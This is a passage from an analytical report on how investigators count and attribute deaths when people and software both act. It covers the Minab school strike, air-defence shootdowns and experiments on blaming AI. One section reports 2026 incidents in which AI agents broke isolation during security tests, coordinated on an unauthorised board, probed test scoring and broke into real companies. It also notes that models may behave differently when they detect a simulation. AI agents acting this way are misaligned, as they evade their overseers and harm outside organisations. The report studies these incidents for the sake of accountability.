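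In a third case, two official bodies have given different accounts of who killed a group of hostages. During the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, gunmen held about 15 people at the house of Pessi Cohen in Be'eri, a kibbutz near Gaza. An Israeli tank fired at the house during the fighting, and 13 hostages died. Barak Hiram, the general in command there, later told the New York Times that he had ordered the tank to break in "even at the cost of civilian casualties".

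An Israeli military inquiry reported in July 2024 that the gunmen had probably murdered most of the hostages and that tank fire had harmed no civilians inside the house, although shrapnel had hit two outside. It defended the commanders' decisions and said further examination was necessary. A month earlier, a United Nations commission of inquiry had found that Israeli tank fire killed "some or all" of the 13. Hadas Dagan, one of two hostages who survived, has said a tank shell killed her husband as he lay beside her.

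The findings conflict most clearly over the people inside the house. The military inquiry rules out any tank deaths there, while the commission thinks it possible that there were many. "Most" and "some" could both be correct only if the tank killed a few hostages outside the house and the gunmen killed the rest. For each family, the answer determines whether Hamas murdered their relative or an attempted rescue caused the death.

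### Lost evidence and interested investigators

Better forensic work might have settled much of this disagreement. Bullet wounds differ from shrapnel wounds, and investigators can often work out where a shell exploded. In Israel, however, so many people died on 7 October that authorities put identification and burial ahead of full autopsies. At Beslan, heavy machinery cleared the school before investigators had properly recorded the scene. Many of the bodies had burned, and investigators never established the exact cause of death for about a third of the victims. They therefore had no sound basis for the official claim that the troops' weapons had harmed no hostages.

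In Moscow, officials both lost and withheld evidence. The security forces did not reveal the gas's formula even to Russian courts and investigators, and the papers of the crisis team that ran the operation were destroyed. Relatives could see medical files but could not copy them, show them to independent experts, or speak to the experts who had examined the bodies.

The investigators also had ties to the people they should have been investigating. The deputy head of the FSB, Russia's security service, commanded the crisis team, and FSB officials sat on the team that investigated the siege. The lead investigator's plans from December 2002 and January 2003 concentrated on the attackers, their explosives and their accomplices, and the first plan did not cover the rescue at all. Under such an arrangement, investigators can protect officials by leaving questions out of the plan, without falsifying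 any findings.

An army team with access to the site examined the army's own conduct at Be'eri. The United Nations commission was independent of the army, but Israel refused to cooperate with it and denied it access. Readers have reason to be cautious about both conclusions.

Puerto Rico's government also had an interest in a low figure, but it gave outside researchers the death register, accepted their result and raised its own toll. The researchers recommended legal protection for doctors who certify that a death is related to a disaster, which would give doctors one less reason to stay silent. It would be sensible to offer this protection before an AI crisis, when nobody yet knows which hospitals will lose power. Under California's proposal for emergency shutdowns, the state's own emergency office would investigate each of the state's orders. An outside body with a right to the records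 would be more credible.

### What changes when the attacker is software

The theatre siege and Fukushima both left physical evidence of the danger that responders faced. Investigators of the siege could weigh the explosives, about 76 kg in TNT equivalent, and work out the damage they would have done. Researchers at Fukushima could measure radiation in the soil. The danger from AI agents lies in what they would have done next, and the only evidence of that may be on the servers, so a strike on the data centre could destroy what investigators need to judge whether the strike was necessary.

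Investigators could rerun an AI model, which they cannot do with the attackers in a siege. If the developer still has the model, researchers could run it many times in a simulated city and record how often it causes deaths. This could produce a much better estimate than the invented figure of 500. But the model might behave differently if it detected the simulation, and the simulated grid and hospitals would have to closely resemble the real ones.

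The counting methods also assume that the hazard does not falsify the records. Maria knocked out the electronic register in Puerto Rico, and staff collected paper certificates and took them to San Juan for entry. The average delay between a death and its registration rose from 12 days to 17, but the certificates remained nearly complete for age and sex. Unlike a storm, agents that can falsify a radar track might also be able to change the time on a ventilator's log, and so change whether a patient appeared to have died before or after the officials cut her power. Investigators would need evidence that the agents could not reach, such as paper notes and nurses' memories.

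A siege ends when the attackers are dead or in custody, but officials may not know when an AI attack is over if copies of the agents survive on other machines. They could keep emergency measures in place for months, which would make it harder for statisticians to choose an end date for the death count and for courts to separate deaths caused by the emergency from deaths caused by emergency policy.

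The latitude that the European Court gave the authorities over the assault in Moscow may not fully apply to a response to an attack by AI agents. The judges stressed that the siege had taken the authorities by surprise and exceeded anything known before. The first government to face a deadly attack by AI agents could say the same about its scale. It would find it harder to claim surprise, because officials took part in exercises about such an attack in 2025 and agents broke into real companies in 2026. Failing to prepare is also harder to excuse when the preparation is ordinary. A city can keep a list of residents on ventilators, and enough batteries to supply them, without knowing anything about AI.

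## Investigations of deaths where machines and people both acted

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were in class. American targeting records were out of date and still listed the site as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The officers who planned the strikes used the Maven Smart System, a *decision-support system*. Such software ranks or recommends options, such as targets, but a person formally makes the decision.

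Minab was a human attack assisted by AI, not an AI-caused crisis. People chose to go to war, approved the targets and launched the missiles. But investigators have still had to work out what part software played in a human decision, as they would with the airliner in the invented case.

### How many people died at Minab

Iranian authorities told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*, from the same month, gives 168. Several later counts are lower. A United Nations fact-finding mission used local authorities' figure of at least 156, according to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives more than 150. The lowest, 58, is the number of victims that Hengaw, a human rights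 group, had confirmed after three weeks. It is weak evidence because it comes through Iran Prism, an anonymous website that accuses the Iranian government of inflating casualty figures.

| Source | When | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities | March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Amnesty International | March | 168 | More than 100 |
| UN mission, from local authorities | September | At least 156 | 120 |
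| Los Angeles Times | September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Hengaw, according to Iran Prism | After three weeks | 58 confirmed | Not given |

The counts still differed in November, when a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic gave a toll of more than 170. Press totals of 177 or 178 include the deaths from a second strike the same day, on a sports complex in the town of Lamerd.

Hengaw's figure is best treated as a minimum, because identifying victims one by one takes time and Iran had shut down the internet. Human Rights Watch could not safely speak to witnesses or families, and could only match some names on lists of the dead with those on body bags and coffins. If officials ordered a blackout to stop AI agents, it would also make the deaths it caused harder to count.

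### From suspicion of AI to a chain of human failures

Physical evidence made it unlikely that a stray missile had hit the school. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026), published a week after the attack, found that a wall separated the school from the naval compound and that the school had its own entrance from the street. The missiles had hit several buildings directly, which suggested accurate guided weapons. Amnesty International counted 12 other structures hit in the compound. Someone had apparently selected the school building as a target, and investigators had to find out who and why.

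An Israeli military spokesperson was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might be responsible, since "other nations have Tomahawks", according to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026). The UN mission later noted that the United States was the only party to the war with Tomahawks. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had drawn up the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

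In the first days after the school strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, traces this to reports that the US military had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and to a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how far the military had relied on AI in Iran. The reports and the quarrel were good reasons to ask whether AI played a part in the school strike, but they were not evidence that it did.

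On 18 March former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. Central Command keeps target lists that analysts have built up over decades, and the compound had probably been on one of them. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is neither. Human analysts had missed changes in the satellite pictures, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also describes human error as the key factor and Claude as unlikely to be the primary cause.

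Much of the March account describes how the military normally chooses targets. Albergotti's sources could not say whether anyone had asked for a closer review of this target. Maven uses Claude but also does much else, so clearing Claude does not clear Maven.

In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account of many small failures that added up. Builders had finished the walls and separate entrances by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Bloomberg had reported in June that one analyst noticed changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven with its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

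There was little time to catch the error. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had once needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Hegseth had meanwhile cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had chosen to leave them out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

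The same officials said that some staff at Central Command also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract says.

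After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some errors. The additions suggest an automatic check was feasible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the war. American courts generally refuse to treat a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly because doing so might discourage companies from making improvements.

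The March and September accounts are mostly consistent. The first explains how the school got onto a target list, and the second adds why nobody took it off. The school remained a target because every check failed. If the analyst's note had reached the main database, or someone had compared two satellite pictures in February, the missiles would probably have gone elsewhere. Any failure without which the missiles would have gone elsewhere is a but-for cause of all the deaths. The missing warning from Maven is the hardest to classify, because it counts as a failure only if users were entitled to expect a warning, and Palantir denies that they were.

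Maven could also have contributed to the deaths even if it worked perfectly. Suppose that a proper check of one target takes half an hour. Checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is about six working days for a team of ten and about three months for one person. Software that prepares targets faster does not speed up this check unless someone has built the check into it. Commanders who planned at Maven's speed with one civilian-harm officer decided how much checking there would be, whether or not they saw it that way.

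### Negligence, recklessness and the law of war

Under the laws of war, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The attack must also be proportionate. In case of doubt, a building such as a school is presumed to be civilian. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) applies this presumption to Minab.

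The last two rules offer little protection when a record is out of date. An officer who reads that a building belongs to the navy has no doubt about its status, so the presumption does not apply. He will also expect few civilian deaths and so judge the strike proportionate. The duty to verify therefore matters most here. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) adds that the use of guided missiles shows the planners had selected the building in advance, which would normally have given them time to check it.

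A state can be responsible for a failure to verify even if no individual is guilty of a war crime. Human Rights Watch explains that a war crime requires an individual to have acted deliberately or recklessly. In March, Amnesty International said that if the attackers had not recognised the building as a school, the planning was grossly negligent. If they knew about the school and attacked without precautions, such as waiting until night, it said they had recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack, which prosecutors should investigate as a war crime. Amnesty International cites the provincial governor as saying that the missiles hit at 10.45 am. A strike at night would have spared the children even if the planners had never realised the building was a school.

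In its report of 17 September, the UN mission treated the attack as reckless. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes its finding that the United States had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission based this on the American failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was military. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the mission's reports, and a State Department official said the government gave the findings no credibility. The mission cannot bring charges, but prosecutors can use its findings.

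The mission's argument is weakest on who was aware of the risk. The mission attributes awareness to the United States, but a court trying an individual would have to find that the person was aware. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may have had no part in the strike, and the officers who approved it may never have heard of the analyst. An organisation can have all the information it needs to avoid a mistake without any of its members being reckless. A prosecutor would have a better case against a commander who knew that the records were old and that civilian-harm reviews had stopped, and still approved the list.

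Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, examined the evidence for a legal violation. Their second part addressed American accountability.

### A finished inquiry and no report

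The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it had not published them by late November. The inquiry is an army 15-6 investigation, in which a commander appoints someone to establish the facts and recommend action, as Lawfare explains. It can lead to disciplinary measures. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered it in March and told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

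In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the authorities had given no answers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress made the same complaint on 13 July. The next day, Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By September, officials were telling the Los Angeles Times that investigators had almost finished their report months earlier.

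In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News, a strongly partisan outlet, repeated Bloomberg's account in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 22 November, the Russian summary of The Atlantic's article still described the causes of the strike as unexplained.

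The public therefore knows the inquiry mainly through anonymous officials, who may be right about every failure they describe but choose which ones to disclose. Amnesty International asked in March that investigators examine how the military had used AI at each step, from assessing intelligence to taking precautions. A full answer would have to include what Maven displayed about the school, who looked at it and for how long.

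### Two air-defence crews

The invented case of the missile crew resembles real ones. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be heading for the battery. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

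A British board of inquiry attributed the Tornado's loss to several causes. The system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poorer view of the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board also thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

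In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised a largely automatic way of operating, in which crews learned to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. With the same number of sorties and 1,000 enemy missiles, only about 0.4% would be false.

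On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistakenly believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. One operator also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left.

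Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's inquiry, compared these recordings with what the crew remembered. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and blamed stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle, and recommended no discipline for the captain, who had less than four minutes to decide. Equipment that works as designed can still make a correct number easy to misread. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted the findings but wanted a clearer display of altitude on the ship's large screens.

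The remedy for each of the two errors makes the other more likely. If the navy had taught the Vincennes crew to trust the computer more than their own expectations, the airliner might have landed in Dubai, but the same lesson would have made the Patriot losses more likely. At Minab the software apparently reproduced an outdated record accurately, so distrust would have helped only if it had led someone to check the record against a recent picture.

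In the invented case, the recordings might mislead investigators too. Fogarty could use the Aegis tapes to correct the crew's memories because nobody had tampered with the signal. If AI agents forged the radar track, the battery's tapes would show a diving aircraft, as the officer remembered. The tapes would be good evidence of what she saw, but investigators would need a second source to establish what was in the sky, such as the airliner's own flight recorder or a civilian radar that the agents had not reached.

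American officials also said at first that the Vincennes had been in international waters, and Crowe acknowledged only in 1992 that it had been in Iranian waters. In 1996, almost eight years after the deaths, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families in Iran without admitting liability. The settlement did not require the two governments to agree about blame.

In these cases people decided to fire. In a drone attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026, software reportedly chose the target. A death in such an attack comes closer to a machine death than any at Minab, because no person picks the victim. But the people who launch the drone mean it to kill, so it has not escaped human control. They would be responsible much as Himmelreich describes for commanders of autonomous weapons. The software's role would also be harder to prove than at sea, because a drone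 that explodes usually destroys most of the evidence of what its computer was doing.

### What the agent incidents of 2026 left behind

The AI agents that broke into real companies in 2026 killed nobody, but investigators could study their behaviour in unusual detail. After the breach at Hugging Face in July, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

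An investigator of the Minab strike has to ask officers what they were thinking months earlier, and the officers may have forgotten or have reason to lie. METR could read what the agents had written at the time, and few inquiries into human decisions have comparable records. Such records still need caution, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what produces its behaviour, and because the records normally come from the company under investigation.

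The records do not show how much of the cause to assign to the agents and how much to the people who set up the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured, and with the right settings the models presumably would not have reached outside systems. They would also have done no harm if they had recognised that the companies were real and stopped. Both the settings and the models' behaviour were therefore but-for causes.

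Whether a company emphasises the configuration error or the model's behaviour affects what it does next. An engineer can correct a faulty setting in an afternoon, so describing a breach as a configuration error makes it sound like a small problem. It is much harder to change how a model behaves when a faulty setting gives it access it should not have, and the company may have to stop training or using the model while it tries. Accidents with hazardous materials are a useful comparison, because investigators who blame a laboratory worker for leaving a cage open will also want to know what was in it.

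The companies acted as though both explanations were partly right. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After an agent got past a network restriction on 20 September, it paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies also promised to let independent evaluators work on the inside, which could give a future investigator access before an incident as well as after it.

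Governments moved more slowly on enforceable rules. Besides the bills and orders described earlier, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so violating it would not in itself be illegal, even if a company withheld its agents' records after a deadly incident.

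The timing of the disclosures shows another advantage of more than one party keeping records. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face had kept no logs, investigators would have depended entirely on the company whose agents had attacked it.

### Evidence to secure before anyone corrects it

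After a disaster, responsible people try to correct whatever went wrong, which can destroy evidence. An analyst who learns about Minab will want to relabel the school at once. Palantir has already changed Maven. Both changes are sensible, but an investigator who opens the database or the software now will not see what the planners saw in February. She needs a copy of the records as they were at the time of the strike, the history of who edited them, and the version of the software then in use. To investigate an AI agent, she would also need the model and its settings so that she could run it again.

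Logs should show what each person had in front of them as well as what they did. An investigator who reads "target approved, 09:12" cannot tell whether the officer studied three pictures or clicked through forty targets in ten minutes. Designers could record which images an officer opened and for how long. Officers might dislike this, but it would protect those who had checked carefully.

With those records, investigators can work out who could have stopped the death. Stopping it required the authority to intervene, enough information to see the need and enough time to act. The launch crew that fired the Tomahawks could perhaps have refused the order, but coordinates alone would have given them no reason to. The analyst in 2019 had the information and seven years, but apparently no means of changing the target list. Someone who set the pace of the campaign, or who decided to leave out the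 civilian-harm team, had authority and time, and could have asked for the information. An inquiry that looks only at the last person to touch the weapon will tend to produce a moral crumple zone.

Investigators also need to be independent of the people they may have to blame. Cooper ordered the inquiry into the Minab strike, which his own command had carried out. Fogarty was on the staff of the same command when he investigated the Vincennes. These ties don't prove that either inquiry was dishonest, and the leaked findings on Minab reflect badly on the Pentagon. But a commander who appoints the investigator is badly placed to ask whether he allowed too little time.

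Another inquiry from the Iran war shows how an investigation's scope can limit its findings. The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* reports that army investigators set out to establish the facts of an Iranian attack on an American outpost, not to look for wrongdoing, and recommended no discipline. Soldiers had alleged that commanders knew the outpost lacked defences against drones. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, wants an outside investigation because the military "investigating itself just isn't really working".

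There is a good argument for investigating facts separately from fault, since witnesses speak more freely when nobody will use their words to punish them. Civil aviation investigators work this way and have made flying much safer. But the separation works only if a second body then examines wrongdoing and the first publishes its findings. A legislature could set up both bodies before an AI crisis, with a right to the companies' records and a deadline for the report. The deadline matters because operators elsewhere may be using the same software with equally old data while they wait to learn what went wrong.

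## Experiments on how people blame humans and AI

People decide whom to blame without waiting for an inquiry. Many critics blamed AI for the Minab strike within days. After a crisis at home, some people who had already decided whom to blame could serve on a jury. Psychologists study such judgements by giving people a short story about a harm and asking them to rate everyone involved. Their stories have covered car crashes, bank theft and missile strikes, but apparently never an AI attack that leads people to kill.

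### One bank theft in several versions

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies about a theft from a fictional bank. They recruited participants in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen the losses. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown's contribution and without the AI's.

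The first study had 50 participants. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2 for causing the losses, 78.4 and 45 for blame, and 67.9 and 38.1 for foresight. Participants rated each party separately, so the ratings can add up to more than 100 and are not shares of the blame.

In the story, Brown's request triggered the theft, so his request and the AI's hacking are both but-for causes. But participants rated the losses as more likely without Brown (38) than without the AI (16). Perhaps some assumed that another user would soon have made a similar request.

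The second study, with about 160 people, varied who chose the crime. One group read about *misuse*, in which Brown tells the AI to hack the bank. The other two groups read about *misalignment*, in which an AI does something its user and developer did not want. One of these groups read the basic story. The other read a version in which Brown only mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign, and the AI works out that money would increase its own influence. A third study, also with 160 people, swapped the roles so that the AI made the request and Brown did the hacking.

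| Story | AI as cause | Brown as cause | AI's blame | Brown's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

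The ratings depended heavily on who chose to commit a crime. Brown's blame rating was 87 when he ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out. When the AI chose to hack, his rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose from 47 to 74. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made almost no difference.

Surprisingly, Brown still got an average of 49 in the third story, where he asked the AI for nothing. The standard deviation was 35, so many participants rated him far above or below the average rather than agreeing that he was about half to blame.

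Participants also blamed a human more than an AI in the same role. Brown received a blame rating of 94 when he chose to hack, compared with 74 for the AI. This comparison is less reliable than those within a single study, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately and the later group was about seven years older on average.

The fourth study added the system's developer. In the misuse version, the developer had learned from its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer's blame at 78, Brown's at 88 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, the AI chose the crime and the developer had not tested it properly. Participants rated the developer and the AI similarly as causes. They rated Brown at about 38 as a cause, compared with 51 in the story without a developer, even though in this story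 he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings.

In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, participants rated the tool's blame at 79 and the model's at 70, while Brown's rating fell from 50 to 28. So people may blame a human less when a story names more culprits. If that also holds for officials, they might get less blame when the first news reports of a crisis name the agents, their developer and the firm that ran them than when the reports name only the agents.

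Carro and Lagnado argue that their results count against a responsibility gap, because participants still blamed people when an AI had acted by itself. But the philosophers who worry about a gap doubt that anyone *deserves* the blame, and participants' willingness to blame someone doesn't settle that. It could even support Danaher's fear of scapegoating. The developer had also done something wrong in every story, so none of the five studies tested the case that produces the gap, in which the developer was careful.

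### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Earlier research on self-driving cars seemed to give opposite answers. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. In some stories only the second driver made a mistake, by steering the car off a safe course and into the pedestrian. In others both drivers made mistakes, the main driver by failing to swerve and the second by failing to intervene.

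When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed humans and machines about equally, with averages of 53 and 50. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the human more, by about 17 points in one study and 13 in another. A machine acting as main driver got 68 when the second driver was also a machine, but 57 for the same mistake when the second driver was human. The journal version appeared in 2020 as "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes." In the *Benavides* case, a jury later assigned the driver of a Tesla twice as much fault as the company, which fits the pattern but is only one verdict.

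*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. Its two studies had 198 and 317 participants, who each read five or six stories about a car with a single driver. The difference between human and machine was small, and in the second study it was inconclusive for simple situations. The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more. In the second study, average blame was about 73 points for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones.

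The most important difference between the two experiments is probably the number of drivers. If a machine drives alone, no human in the car could have prevented the crash. If a human is also driving, people may expect him to prevent a crash, even when the machine does most of the driving. Awad and colleagues also had participants rate a human and a machine in the same story, so they could weigh one against the other, whereas Franklin and colleagues showed each participant only one kind of driver. In addition, Awad and colleagues averaged the ratings of the car and its manufacturer. But these differences don't fully explain the different results, because Awad and colleagues found no extra blame for the machine even when only the machine made a mistake.

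Dilemmas are different again because every option may do harm. *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child's life at risk. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI. Participants held all three to much the same standard but blamed them differently depending on what they decided. Malle and colleagues suggest that people can excuse a pilot by thinking of his orders and superiors, but are slower to see a machine as part of a chain of command. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), Malle and Scheutz also conclude that people apply the same norms to human and artificial decision-makers. In Awad and colleagues' scenarios where the driver had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, participants no longer blamed humans more than machines.

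Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about both blame for past conduct and responsibility for future conduct. In two experiments with 200 people each, an AI or a human either advised a court on bail or made the decision. Participants blamed the two about equally for bad outcomes, but were more inclined to say that a human had the duty and authority to protect the defendant's rights and prevent new crimes. People could similarly blame AI agents for an attack while still holding a city's officials responsible for protecting patients.

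The results vary just as much outside cars and courts. Carro and Lagnado cite one study of everyday collaboration in which people gave AI more of the responsibility, one of health care in which they judged humans and AI about equally, and one of farming in which they blamed a robot less than a person or company that made the same decision. People seem to have no general tendency to blame either humans or machines more.

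### Blame that software cannot bear

A jury can't order software to pay damages, so any blame jurors would assign to an AI has to go somewhere else. In a November 2026 paper, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied where it goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors, each judging two of four stories about unintended harm. In one, an AI system deletes a business's data without asking, after the man who managed the server ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, a man gives his friend an AI-written diet plan, and the friend, who has had kidney problems, ignores advice to see a doctor. The other two involve a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a leaked manuscript.

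The jurors first assigned percentages of the fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. About 36% of them gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

Three of the jurors had begun with identical figures for the manuscript story, including 15% for the AI. The last column of the table shows what the victim would receive for a $100,000 loss if his award were reduced in proportion to his own fault and everyone paid.

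| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| One gives the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| One increases every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| One shifts fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for cases in which the AI's share goes to the victim or user instead of the company. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 cases (73%). Many of these jurors had only increased the remaining shares in proportion, which doesn't mean they had changed their minds about anyone. If proportional increases don't count, blame leaked in 26 of 95 cases (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI leads some jurors to judge people more harshly, though it comes from few cases.

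Jurors put much of the fault on the victims in some stories. After the AI had been ruled out, they assigned victims an average of 64% of the fault in the diet story and 41% in the story about the deleted data. Most jurors assigned the company none in the diet story, but Nguyen and colleagues had written that story so that the company did not contribute to the harm.

In the invented crisis, blame could shift from the agents to the officials who cut the power. Suppose a juror would assign 40% of the fault for a patient's death to the agents, 30% to the developer and 30% to the officials. The developer's share would be 70% if it took on the agents' share, 50% if the juror divided the agents' share between the developer and the officials in proportion to their own shares, and 30% if the officials took on all of it. If damages were $5 million, the officials were immune and the developer paid only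 its own percentage, the family would receive $3.5 million, $2.5 million or $1.5 million, even though the juror could hold the same view of what happened in all three cases.

### Liability cliffs

A small change in a juror's percentages can have an even larger effect where the law has a *liability cliff*, a level of fault at which the amount someone receives or owes jumps. Without a cliff, a victim with 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000. Under *contributory negligence*, the same victim gets nothing. A milder rule bars compensation only if the victim has at least half the fault.

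Under *joint and several liability*, a company with 1% of the fault may have to pay the victim's whole award, for example if the other defendant is bankrupt. In a milder version, only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay the whole award.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would adjust their percentages of fault to put a victim on the better side of a cliff. They taught about two-thirds of the participants one rule with a cliff, and the others only rules without one. Everyone then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

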